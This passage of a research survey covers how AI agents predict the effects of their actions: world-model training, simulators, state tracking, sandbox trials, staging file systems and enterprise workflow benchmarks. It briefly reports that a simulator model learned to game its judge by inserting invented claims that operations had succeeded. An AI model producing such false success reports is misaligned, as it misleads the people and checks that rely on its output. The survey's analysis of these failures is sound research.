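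Write h for the history, a for the action and o for the recorded observation. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

L = − Σ log P(o | h, a)

where the sum runs over all recorded steps. Language models learn to continue any text in the same way, but here only the environment's replies count. Suppose a log contains `cat notes.txt`, which prints a file. To predict the output, the model has to find the command that wrote the file and apply any later edits, so predicting observations can teach a network to keep track of the state.

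### Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which Alibaba's Qwen team published in June, describes two models that simulate seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering tools, other tool calls, web search, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For phones, websites and desktops, the models read and write lists of the elements on the screen instead of images. The team collected more than 10 million traces from its own sandboxes, public recordings and earlier runs of its agents.

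Training had three stages:

1. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict the observations in traces. It also read specialized texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, because simulating a hospital's software takes medical knowledge.
2. In supervised training, the model learned to reason before predicting. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 predictions, and a judge model kept the best attempt if it was good enough. This left 7,094 examples.
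3. In reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely, the model predicted one step from each of about 92,000 traces. A judge model scored most of the predictions, and program code checked some of them.

For terminals, the prompt can specify the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and current folder. A developer can also add conditions. In one example, the disk has only 2 GB free, so a large package should download completely and then fail to unpack.

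The judge compares each prediction with the real observation on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Output that the history determines must match exactly, but the contents of files that existed before the trace began only have to be plausible, and process numbers only need the right format. These criteria suit a practice environment, which can simulate any realistic computer. But an agent about to overwrite a file needs to know what is on this particular computer, and a prediction with plausible but invented file contents could mislead it and still score well.

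During reinforcement learning, the model also learned to exploit the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Inventing a report of success is a particularly harmful error for an effect model. The team reduced the problem by using the program checks and giving the judge stricter instructions.

The test set has 2,170 steps from real agent runs, scored from 0 to 100.

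| Model | Terminal | Software engineering | All seven environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| The same size after training | 54.0 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| The same size after training | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |

The training helped the smaller model most. The larger one had the best overall score, but Claude Opus 4.8 did better on terminals without this training. Newer general models have also caught up. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reported terminal scores of 55.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.7 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using only the benchmark's standard prompt.

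In a separate experiment, the Qwen team applied reinforcement learning only to terminal traces. The terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for other tool calls. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some may come from the model learning what kind of answer the judge prefers.

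The trained model can also replace a real environment while an agent learns. After practising in simulations of everyday computer work, a smaller Qwen agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general Qwen model as the simulator, the agent gained 1.3 points on the first benchmark and nothing on the second. Without a detailed starting state, both the simulator's accuracy and the agent's gains decline.

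### One step and many steps

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning, or further training on examples from the task, improves predictions in five text environments. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the recorded text exactly and was right about whether the task was complete. The prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2024 and 2025.

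| Environment | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (laboratory experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (an online store) | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online services) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

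In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the effect model received facts that the agent couldn't see, such as what was inside closed cabinets. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a small network can learn the rules and apply them to a known state, but not that it can guess hidden facts. StableToolBench depends heavily on such facts. For example, when asked for the banks in one region, the real service returned a single name, while the model invented a detailed record for a different bank. Accuracy in the first three environments leveled off after about 20,000 traces, but in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 examples.

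Small errors can accumulate over many steps. If errors were independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy would get 20 steps entirely right 98% of the time, and a model with 79% accuracy less than 1% of the time. Not every error affects the task, so Li and colleagues had an agent complete tasks inside the effect model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. The average ratio was 0.96 for ALFWorld, 0.91 for SciWorld and 0.92 for TextWorld, but only 0.67 for WebShop. Starting the WebShop simulations with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to almost 1.

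The ratio also depends on which agents produced the training data. A SciWorld model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o traces had a ratio of only 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that makes different mistakes. Training on 1,000 traces from each of four agents instead, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised this to 0.81. But the same change lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75.

These models can improve agents' results. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase before making it and continue shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to two such checks, success rose from 18% to 33% for GPT-4-turbo, but only from 61% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another experiment, agents that learned to predict observations before learning to act succeeded more often in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

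### Keeping evidence and state outside the network

Long and colleagues' system, Trace2Env, builds a simulator from traces without training a language model. A language model first turns the traces into a reference work called the "worldbook", which lists the available actions and state variables, rules that seem to hold across traces, and the recorded steps that support them. During a simulation, another language model consults the worldbook and proposes an observation and a list of changes to a stored state. Ordinary software checks the changes before saving them.

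In one example, an agent deletes `report.txt` and the terminal prints nothing. The simulator records the deletion, so a later attempt to read the file gives an error. It treats a fact missing from the stored state as unknown, whereas a STRIPS rule would treat it as false.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Trace2Env raised the terminal score from 55.8 to 65.4 using only 20 traces. Rules alone didn't improve on the list of actions and state variables, but recorded examples did. The difference was much larger over whole tasks:

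| Environment and simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompting alone | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompting alone | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

Agents working in the real environments succeeded in 93% of ALFWorld tasks and 85% of SciWorld tasks. In one failure of a simulator that relied on prompting alone, the agent used a `put` command that ALFWorld doesn't support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and its later predictions stayed consistent with that mistake until the agent completed the task in simulation. Trace2Env correctly predicted that the command would do nothing, and the agent found the right one.

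Documents can also supply facts that the network lacks. *R-WoM* (2025) reports that language models can often identify the immediate result of an action on a computer, but do much worse on full procedures. Its system retrieves software tutorials for the model to consult while predicting, which improved agents' results, especially in longer simulations. Tutorials explain what a menu item normally does, but the model still lacks facts specific to the user's computer, such as what is in a folder.

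### Predicting screens and error messages

*Computer-Using World Model* (2026) applies next-observation prediction to Microsoft Office. Its model first describes in words what an action will change on the screen, then generates the next screenshot from that description. The training data come from agents working in real Office programs, and reinforcement learning then refines the descriptions. An agent can use the predicted screens to compare several actions before choosing one. But a screenshot shows only part of a document, so even a perfect prediction of it may not show that deleting a column broke a formula on another sheet.

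Other systems predict much less. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) used a method called DyMo to train a small model from the company Cohere to write tool calls and predict the "state" that follows. This state is the message that a benchmark's checker returns, and the important part is whether it reports a pass or an error. The model therefore learns to predict whether a call is correct rather than what the call changes.

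After supervised training, the model classified 93.6% of calls correctly, while always guessing the more common result would have scored 71%. Adding the prediction task to reinforcement learning raised the success rate of its tool calls from 82.0% to 86.7%. In a separate evaluation, success rose from 84.3% to 88.4% when the model wrote 64 candidate calls instead of one and chose the one it rated most likely to pass. When Guo and colleagues let the model decline requests if no candidate seemed reliable, it declined 13% of them, and about 94.5% of the calls it made were correct. All the tests involved single requests, so they don't show whether the model can follow the effects of one call into the next. A correctly written call may also have side effects that the checker doesn't examine.

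### Changes that never reach the output

The model is trained to predict only what the agent sees. After `mv`, the agent sees a new shell prompt, whether or not the command overwrote an older file. A model that always predicts a new prompt after `mv` has the lowest possible loss on that step, even if it has learned nothing about overwriting.

The model can still learn from a later observation that the move erased the old contents. If the agent reads `archive/report.txt` after the move and finds the new contents, the model can predict that output only if it accounts for `mv` replacing the old ones. The agent has to read the file, though, because `ls archive` shows the same file name either way. If no later output in any trace depends on a change, training can't distinguish a model that predicts the change from one that doesn't.

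Even when a trace contains a revealing step, training may not use it. In Qwen-AgentWorld's reinforcement learning, terminal traces average 12 steps and the model predicts only one, so a revealing step has about a one in twelve chance of being the target. The Qwen team also removes steps in phone, web and desktop traces where the screen shows no real change. Such steps usually come from slow software, and keeping them would teach the model to copy the previous screen. But the filter would also remove an action whose only effect is off-screen.

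In a sandbox, developers can add the missing signal by making agents inspect files after each change, or by training them to predict state differences like the ones Gupta and colleagues' ServiceNow environment records.

### Actions missing from the logs

Competent agents rarely delete the wrong folder, so their logs contain few examples of what happens when one does. Cleaning the data can remove more mistakes. The Qwen team, for instance, skips steps where an agent gets unusable output, hits an error and tries again. Its test set also comes from capable agents, so high scores are weak evidence of how well a model predicts the results of serious mistakes.

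A log can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. To check predictions about such alternatives, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the board game Diplomacy, where seven players write their orders in secret and a program can compute the result of any set of orders. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on recorded human games, predicted the whole next board correctly in 65% of cases when given every player's orders and in 21% when given only one player's.

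The researchers then replaced that player's orders with different ones. Giving the model the other players' orders again raised its F1 score for predicted changes substantially, from 0.44 to 0.77. When the new orders led to exactly the same board as the old ones, the model wrongly predicted a difference in 60% of cases without the other players' orders and 29% with them. GPT-6 Sol, which the researchers only prompted, made this error more often with the other players' orders (83%) than without them (40%).

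Ni and colleagues explain that a model that isn't given the other players' orders has to generate them, and may generate different ones for each of the agent's options. The resulting difference in predicted outcomes is then attributed to the agent's choice. The same could happen in software when an agent compares `mv` with `mv -n`, which never overwrites. If the model assumes an empty folder for one command and a full one for the other, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the command. A safer method would compare both commands under the same assumptions about the folder, then repeat the comparison under other assumptions.

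Prediction errors do more harm when an agent chooses the action with the highest predicted value, because that action is often one whose value the model overestimates. In the game Diplomacy, when an agent considered more candidate orders without knowing the other players' orders, its predicted gain grew but its real gain did not. In shared software, other users, background jobs and other agents can create similar uncertainty.

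### Keeping track of the current state

An agent may see all the information it needs and still fail to combine it. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with three log files, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move the unlocked files to an archive without touching a locked one. It sees which files are locked at the start, but a background job later switches some of them and reports only which file changed, not its new state. The whole history stays in the prompt, but to know whether a file is currently locked, the agent has to count the switches and account for its own commands.

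The table shows how often the agents' attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

| Model | Acts without reasoning | Reasons before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 3.4–4.8% |

The ranges cover prompts that kept different amounts of earlier reasoning. The amount made little difference in these tasks, which had up to eight steps. In tasks twice as long, keeping all the earlier reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

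Old notes can also mislead the model. In 75 cases, a correct note said that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they weren't. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases, and in all of them the file's lock had also switched earlier. In a repeat of the test, labeling each announcement with its position in the history reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

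Giving the agent an accurate table of every lock didn't help as much as its own reasoning did. Knowing the state is therefore not always enough, because the agent must also apply it to the next action. These models are small, and larger ones may do better. But the rule for updating a lock is very simple, and real software has many more facts that change.

### Does a capable agent need an effect model?

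Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see completely
- its rules don't change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other
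- the agent can pursue goals with many steps, including a choice between two such goals
- for every goal in this class, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that an action a in state s leads to state s′ with an unknown probability p. An experimenter offers the agent a choice of two goals: reach s′ at most k times in n tries of the action, or reach it more than k times. The two goals start with different actions, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. A good agent chooses the more likely goal. As k increases, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is close to np, so dividing the value of k at the switch by n gives an estimate of p.

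For example, suppose that a call to an unreliable service succeeds 30% of the time, and n is 100. The chance of at most 29 successes is 46%, and the chance of at most 30 is 55%, so the best choice switches at k = 30. An agent that makes consistent choices and stays within 10% of the best possible result must switch there too, because choosing the less likely goal on either side would leave it more than 10% short. The estimate is therefore 30/100, which is exactly right. In general, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. However, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results need not reveal such a model.

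The theorem covers side effects only if the agent is also good at goals that involve them. Suppose two computers are identical except that `mv` destroys an older report on the first and keeps a hidden backup of it on the second. If none of the agent's goals depends on the older report, the same choices are best on both computers. Nobody could tell from those choices which computer the agent had learned about, and the agent wouldn't need to know. If some goals require recovering the report, the best choices can differ, and the argument applies again.

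Other assumptions also fit software poorly, since an agent rarely sees the complete state and can't undo a permanent deletion. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent consults the model implicit in its choices before acting, or that it can put its predictions into words. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem in arguing that an agent able to predict feedback should, in principle, do at least as well as one that can't. But the theorem shows the converse, that an agent that performs well has a model, so experiments are needed to find out whether training an agent to predict improves its choices.

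## Testing predicted effects by running actions

An agent can check a prediction by running the action somewhere harmless and comparing the result with the prediction. Unlike replaying old traces, which covers only recorded situations, a new trial can test the situation the agent is about to face. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) treats trials from a saved checkpoint as a stricter test than replay, because a learner can always adjust its model to explain results it has already seen.

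### The predict, run and compare loop

The loop has five steps:

1. Record the state.
2. Write down the predicted state difference before running anything.
3. Run the action in a copy of the environment or in a staging area, which keeps changes away from the real files until somebody accepts them.
4. Record the state again and compare the real difference with the predicted one.
5. If they match, run the action for real or accept the staged changes. If they don't, discard the changes, repair the model and check it against all earlier trials.

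Suppose an agent is about to run `mv report.txt archive`, and the `archive` directory already contains an older `report.txt`. The agent wrongly believes that `mv` backs up any file it overwrites.

| Path | Before | Predicted | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | X | nothing | nothing |
| `archive/report.txt` | Y | X | X |
| `archive/report.txt~` (the backup) | nothing | Y | nothing |

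The command prints nothing and returns 0, so only the last row shows the mistake. The recorded state was correct, so the fault must be in the agent's rule for `mv`. The agent discards the copy and corrects the rule so that it predicts a backup only with the `--backup` option. It then tests the command with that option. This time the prediction matches the result, and the agent can run the command on the real files.

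In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this loop on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions. The agent writes a program that models the game, checks it against every recorded move and uses it to plan. Before each move, the system computes the program's prediction. If the result differs from the prediction, the system cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the language model. The agent makes these moves in the actual game, so a wrong prediction can make it lose a level.

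With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 72.9% on the ten games that took people the most moves. Removing the check during play lowered the score to 52.4%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. In one game, the agent wrongly assumed it could refuel at the same station twice. It made 42 more moves after the first mismatch and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the moves made without the check came after a mismatch in the same plan.

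Checking against earlier trials also helped, as the score fell to 62.3% when Zeng and colleagues removed that step. In one game, a repair improved the program's predictions on the current level but lowered its accuracy across all recorded moves from 97.7% to 65.2%.

On all 25 public games, Schema scored 91.8% and 96.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort levels, while OpenAI's Codex scored 57.4% and 62.3% with the same model. But Rodionov's agent did about as well as Schema with that model using only written notes, so Schema's lead over Codex doesn't show that an agent needs a program. The experiments that remove one part at a time are better evidence that checking helps.

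### When the copy lacks a file

A sandbox trial can miss harmful effects if the sandbox differs from the real environment. Suppose a developer copies the agent's working folder into a sandbox but leaves the archive empty to save space. The agent predicts that a command will create `archive/report.txt` with contents X, and in the sandbox it does. When the agent runs the same command on the real files, the command overwrites an older report already stored at that path.

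Repeating the trial wouldn't help, because the file is missing every time. Before the real run, the agent should check that the copy matches the real system on the facts the prediction depends on, in this case whether `archive/report.txt` exists. Another program could still create that file after the check. To guard against this, the agent can use `mv -n`, which doesn't overwrite existing files, or stage the command on top of the real files.

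### Choosing informative trials

A trial is informative only if plausible rules predict different results for it. In the earlier example, three traces of `mv` were consistent with three explanations of when an older version of a file is lost.

| Trial with a file that has an older version | If `mv` never destroys it | If a non-empty folder causes the loss | If a taken name causes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
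| Move into an empty folder | survives | survives | survives |
| Move into a non-empty folder where the name is free | survives | lost | survives |
| Move into a folder where the name is taken | survives | lost | lost |

The first trial can't distinguish the explanations. The other two together always identify the right one. OHCAM, the algorithm of Jewett and colleagues, finds such trials by measuring disagreement:

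Z = − Σ q log₂ q

The sum runs over the possible results, and q is the total probability of the rules that predict a given result. If the three explanations are equally probable, the first trial scores 0 and the others score 0.92 each. A good trial may require setup actions, such as creating a file with the same name, so OHCAM simulates sequences of actions and chooses the first step of the most informative one.

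With 100 actions per planning problem, OHCAM's models solved at least 96% of test tasks in five problems and 70% in the sixth. Models it learned from random actions did much worse. Other learning methods also did better with the data OHCAM collected than with random data.

Failed actions are also informative, because successes can only rule out preconditions. When an action fails, at least one of the facts that were false at the time is a precondition, unless something else caused the failure, such as a network fault.

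Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning*, build this into a program called OLAM. Suppose OLAM tries `mv` on a missing file when the destination name is already taken, and the command fails. OLAM records that at least one of the two conditions matters and doesn't test the same combination again. It could next try an existing file with the name still taken. That command succeeds, so the name doesn't have to be free, and the missing file must have caused the first failure.

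OLAM learned its model from just one small example in 14 of 23 planning problems. Its models averaged above 0.9 in both precision and recall, while random exploration reached 0.45 on one and 0.63 on the other. But OLAM can't represent conditional effects. In Jewett and colleagues' tests, its models solved 20% of tasks in one problem and none in the other five.

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents an algorithm that lets a person investigate a robot or other system without seeing its code. Even with only two actions and five facts, there are 7¹⁰ (about 280 million) possible STRIPS models, so the algorithm settles one detail at a time, such as whether a certain fact is a precondition of a certain action. For each pair of possible answers, it uses a planning program to find a starting state and a sequence of actions whose outcome would differ under the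 two answers. It then runs the sequence in a simulator and discards every model that contains a refuted answer.

Running `mv report.txt archive` twice is a sequence of this kind. If the second command fails because the file is no longer in the current folder, the failure shows both an effect of `mv` (it removes the file from that folder) and a precondition (the file must be there). In tests on ten planning problems, the algorithm needed between 17 and 535 such queries. It assumes that the simulator can start from a chosen state and that STRIPS rules can describe every action, so it couldn't learn the conditions under which `mv` overwrites a file.

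### Actions that can't be repeated

Some trials require a long series of steps. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) designed GLIB for such cases. The agent sets itself random goals that it has never reached and plans with its current, often faulty, model. If it finds no plan, it takes a random action. If a plan fails, the agent learns what to correct in the model. In one example, an agent believes that it can enter any room, plans to enter a locked one and learns that it can't. On one problem with keys and doors, GLIB needed up to a hundred times less data than earlier methods.

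Chitnis and colleagues prove that the model eventually becomes correct, but only if the agent can keep returning to every state it could reach. Their experiments meet this condition by restarting the environment at regular intervals. In one test problem, the agent may destroy a block whenever it touches one, and the restarts bring the destroyed blocks back.

Snapshots of a sandbox serve the same purpose. On a live system, an agent that deletes a database can't try the deletion again under slightly different conditions, and it may also lose the chance to test any other action that needs the database. Agents therefore often have the least direct evidence about the actions whose effects matter most.

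### What clean trials prove

If an action has a bad outcome with probability r, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is again (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If an agent runs an action n times without a bad outcome, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad outcomes is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one bad outcome. After 100 clean trials, the bound is about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single bad outcome in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

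Even 3,000 trials without a bad outcome may be too few for an action that an agent takes often. They don't rule out a bad-outcome rate of just under 1 in 1,000, and at that rate an agent that takes the action 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of causing at least one bad outcome.

The trials must also start from different states. Most commands are deterministic, so running `mv` 3,000 times from the same snapshot gives about as much evidence as running it once. The bound holds only if testers draw the starting states from the same mix of situations the agent will face. If just 30 of 3,000 clean trials had a file with the same name at the destination, the bound for that situation is about 10%, and if none did, the trials give no bound for it.

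In a related result, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that tests of an AI model's behavior can't reliably estimate the risk from a rare trigger if the tests would encounter that trigger only about once on average.

### When evidence goes stale

Trial results can also be wrong when the software or its settings differ from those tested. If an administrator has configured `mv` on the test machine to keep backups, overwritten files will survive in thousands of trials, but they won't survive on a machine without that setting. An update or a new background rule in a company's database can make earlier results wrong too. After such a change, the count of clean trials restarts from zero for every action that the change could affect.

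Verma and colleagues point out that their algorithm can query the system again after an update. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) reduce the work by starting from the old model. Their program uses a few new observations to identify which rules may have changed, then queries the system about those rules. The amount of work grows with the size of the change.

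New restrictions on actions are hard to detect from ordinary logs. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, a rover could once collect rock samples with a half-charged battery, but after an update it needs a full one. If the rover never tries with a half-charged battery, its log contains no failure. A query can make the rover try this. If the rover normally chooses the shortest plan, an unexpectedly long one also suggests that the shorter plan no longer works.

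Developers can save the starting state, software version, settings and result of every trial, then rerun the trials after an update. Any difference in the results shows that a rule has changed, but the reruns can't detect changes in situations the saved trials don't cover.

### Staging changes with YoloFS

A staging area avoids the problem of an incomplete copy because the agent works with the real files while the system holds back the agent's changes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and then built YoloFS, a Linux file system for coding agents (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

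When an agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. It maps each changed path to a new version, an existing file elsewhere, or nothing. The agent sees the files as if its changes had taken effect. The user later reviews the changes and accepts or rejects them, which the agent can't do.

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. For every rename, YoloFS also records what was at the destination before. If `mv` silently overwrites an older report, this record identifies the overwritten version.

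Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code style check that also deleted source files. The cause was sometimes visible in a short script and sometimes hidden in a compiled program. The prompts contained no hint to look for damage.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them.

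In one of these three tasks, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script replaced the project's settings, and the agent judged the new ones safe. Accurate information about the effects wasn't enough, because the agent also had to decide whether the task called for them.

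Writing a prediction first might have helped here. An agent that had predicted "copy the source code and leave the original in place" would have had to explain why the result was different. The experiment didn't require predictions, so it tests the inspection and undo parts of the loop but not the comparison of predictions with results.

The damaged projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to notice. A large build can change thousands of files, and one harmful change among them would be harder to find. Newer models may also judge the changes better than Sonnet 4.6 did.

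On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Each task involved a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so the results don't show how well YoloFS works over a long project.

### Dry runs and delayed undo

Some commands have a dry-run option, which lists planned changes without making them, though others, such as `mv`, don't. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete. The option acts as an effect model written by the command's programmer, and it reads the real files, so it doesn't depend on a copy. But it covers only the effects that the programmer chose to list. `make -n` prints the commands that a build would run, and if one of them is a script that deletes source files, the output may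 show only the script's name.

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose NaSh, a command line that accepts requests in ordinary language and lets users undo the results. They note that when changes are staged, other programs can't use them until the user accepts them, and accepting them usually ends the chance to undo. NaSh would instead change the real files immediately and keep the old versions, so a user could work with the results for days before undoing a command.

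Undoing one command after others have run can cause conflicts. NaSh could detect that a later command changed the same file by comparing version numbers. It's harder to detect that a later program depends on a package the user is about to remove. NaSh would also analyze a script's branches and create test folders that make the script take different branches. This would help with cases such as a file that exists only sometimes. The paper presents a design and doesn't report any tests.

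| Method | Where the changes go | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Nowhere | Effects that the command doesn't list |
| Trial in a copy | The copy | Differences between the copy and the real system |
| Staging, as in YoloFS | A separate store, until the user accepts them | Effects outside the file system |
| Delayed undo, as in NaSh | The real files, with old versions kept | Harm that occurs before the user undoes the change |

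### What staging can't take back

Staging and undo work only for changes that the system can hold back or reverse. Deleting a sent email from the sender's mailbox doesn't remove it from the recipient's, and restoring every file on a computer doesn't make a leaked password secret again. Getting money back after a payment may require the recipient's consent.

Such actions have to be checked before they happen. YoloFS can pause a command that tries to read a protected file, such as a private key, and ask the user whether to allow the read. The request names the file, so the user doesn't have to guess what a long command might read. NaSh would block network access unless the user permits it, though its basic design can only allow all of a command's external calls or none.

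Testing actions in a copy of a business system can also have real effects. If a company copies its payment service with the live bank connection intact, a trial payment moves real money. Developers can cut the connection or replace it with a simulated bank, but the simulation may not reproduce the real bank's delays, limits or errors.

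## How well models predict chains of changes in business software

Platforms such as ServiceNow let a company automate its office procedures. An administrator can write a business rule, a script that the platform runs whenever somebody creates, changes or deletes a certain kind of record. If an employee marks an IT problem as top priority, business rules may assign it to a technician, start a timer for the promised response and notify a manager. Each of these changes can trigger rules on other tables. ServiceNow also has workflows, which carry out multi-step procedures. The state difference with 88 entries mentioned earlier came from a single update the agent made to an incident (a report of an IT problem), and 78 of the entries concern records that the platform created in response.

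Companies write their own rules and keep changing them, so the same call can have different effects in two companies that use the same software. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, express this as

s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, c)

where c stands for one company's rules and settings. The formula means that the probability of each next state depends on c as well as on the current state and the action. Strictly speaking, c is part of the state. Nair and colleagues treat it separately because somebody has written it down, and an agent with the right permissions can read it.

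### One assignment, two workflows

In Gupta and colleagues' example, assigning a user one piece of equipment takes away another because of two workflows. The first lowers a user's clearance if a new assignment leaves the user with more than three assets. The second runs whenever a user's clearance changes, and takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user now has.

The company also forbids transferring an asset to a user whose clearance is too low for it. The platform doesn't enforce this policy, so the agent has to follow it without help.

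Suppose a user has clearance level 3 and holds assets A and B, which require level 1, and C, which requires level 3. The agent's task is to assign two more assets, D and E, which also require level 3.

| Event | What the agent sees | User's clearance | User's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The user's record | 3 | A, B, C |
| The agent assigns D | Success | 3 | A, B, C, D |
| The first workflow runs | Nothing | 2 | A, B, C, D |
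| The second workflow runs | Nothing | 2 | A, B |
| The agent assigns E | Success | 2 | A, B, E |

After two success messages, the agent believes that the user holds five assets. The user actually holds three, and the last assignment broke the policy. The second workflow doesn't take E away, because it runs only when a clearance changes. The agent could have caught the problem by rechecking the user's clearance before assigning E, but nothing in the first reply suggested that it should.

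### World of Workflows

Gupta and colleagues, who work at the company Skyfall AI, published World of Workflows in January 2026. It runs on a ServiceNow system for developers, with sample data, more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Agents act through 108 tools. The benchmark has 234 tasks of four kinds:

- 50 office tasks, averaging 13 actions, which the agent should complete without breaking any of ten company policies
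- 50 recorded sequences of actions, in which the model has to find the action that broke a policy
- 67 forward predictions, in which the model receives one to five actions and predicts the database changes after each
- 67 inverse predictions, in which the model receives the database changes and works out which actions caused them

For the office tasks and the recorded sequences, the researchers compared ordinary tool replies with replies that included a log of every database change. The table shows the results for the office tasks.

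| Model | Completed, replies only | Completed without breaking a policy, replies only | Completed, with logs | Completed without breaking a policy, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Every model did better with the logs, but there were only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.1's improvement from 2% to 14% is a change from one task to seven. The logs also made the prompts longer, which doubled the cost of Sonnet 4.5 from $1.79 to $3.60 per task.

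Experts designed the tasks so that hidden workflows would cause violations, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents break policies in ordinary office work. Some tasks are impossible to complete without breaking a policy. The prompt included an instruction to report such tasks, but no model correctly identified one.

Newer models do better but still fail most of the time. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in October, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. Plain agents completed 20% to 35% of 20 tasks without a violation. ServiceNow's own benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, also checks the final state of the database. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that models passed most of the benchmark's individual checks but completed only about half of the tasks.

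The logs made an even larger difference when models looked for violations in recorded sequences. o3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 found the right action and policy in 4–6% of cases with tool replies alone and in 24–42% with logs. In a separate comparison on sequences with a single violation, accuracy rose from 10–20% to 70–80% with logs. Sequences that combined several violations were much harder, perhaps because they were about twice as long.

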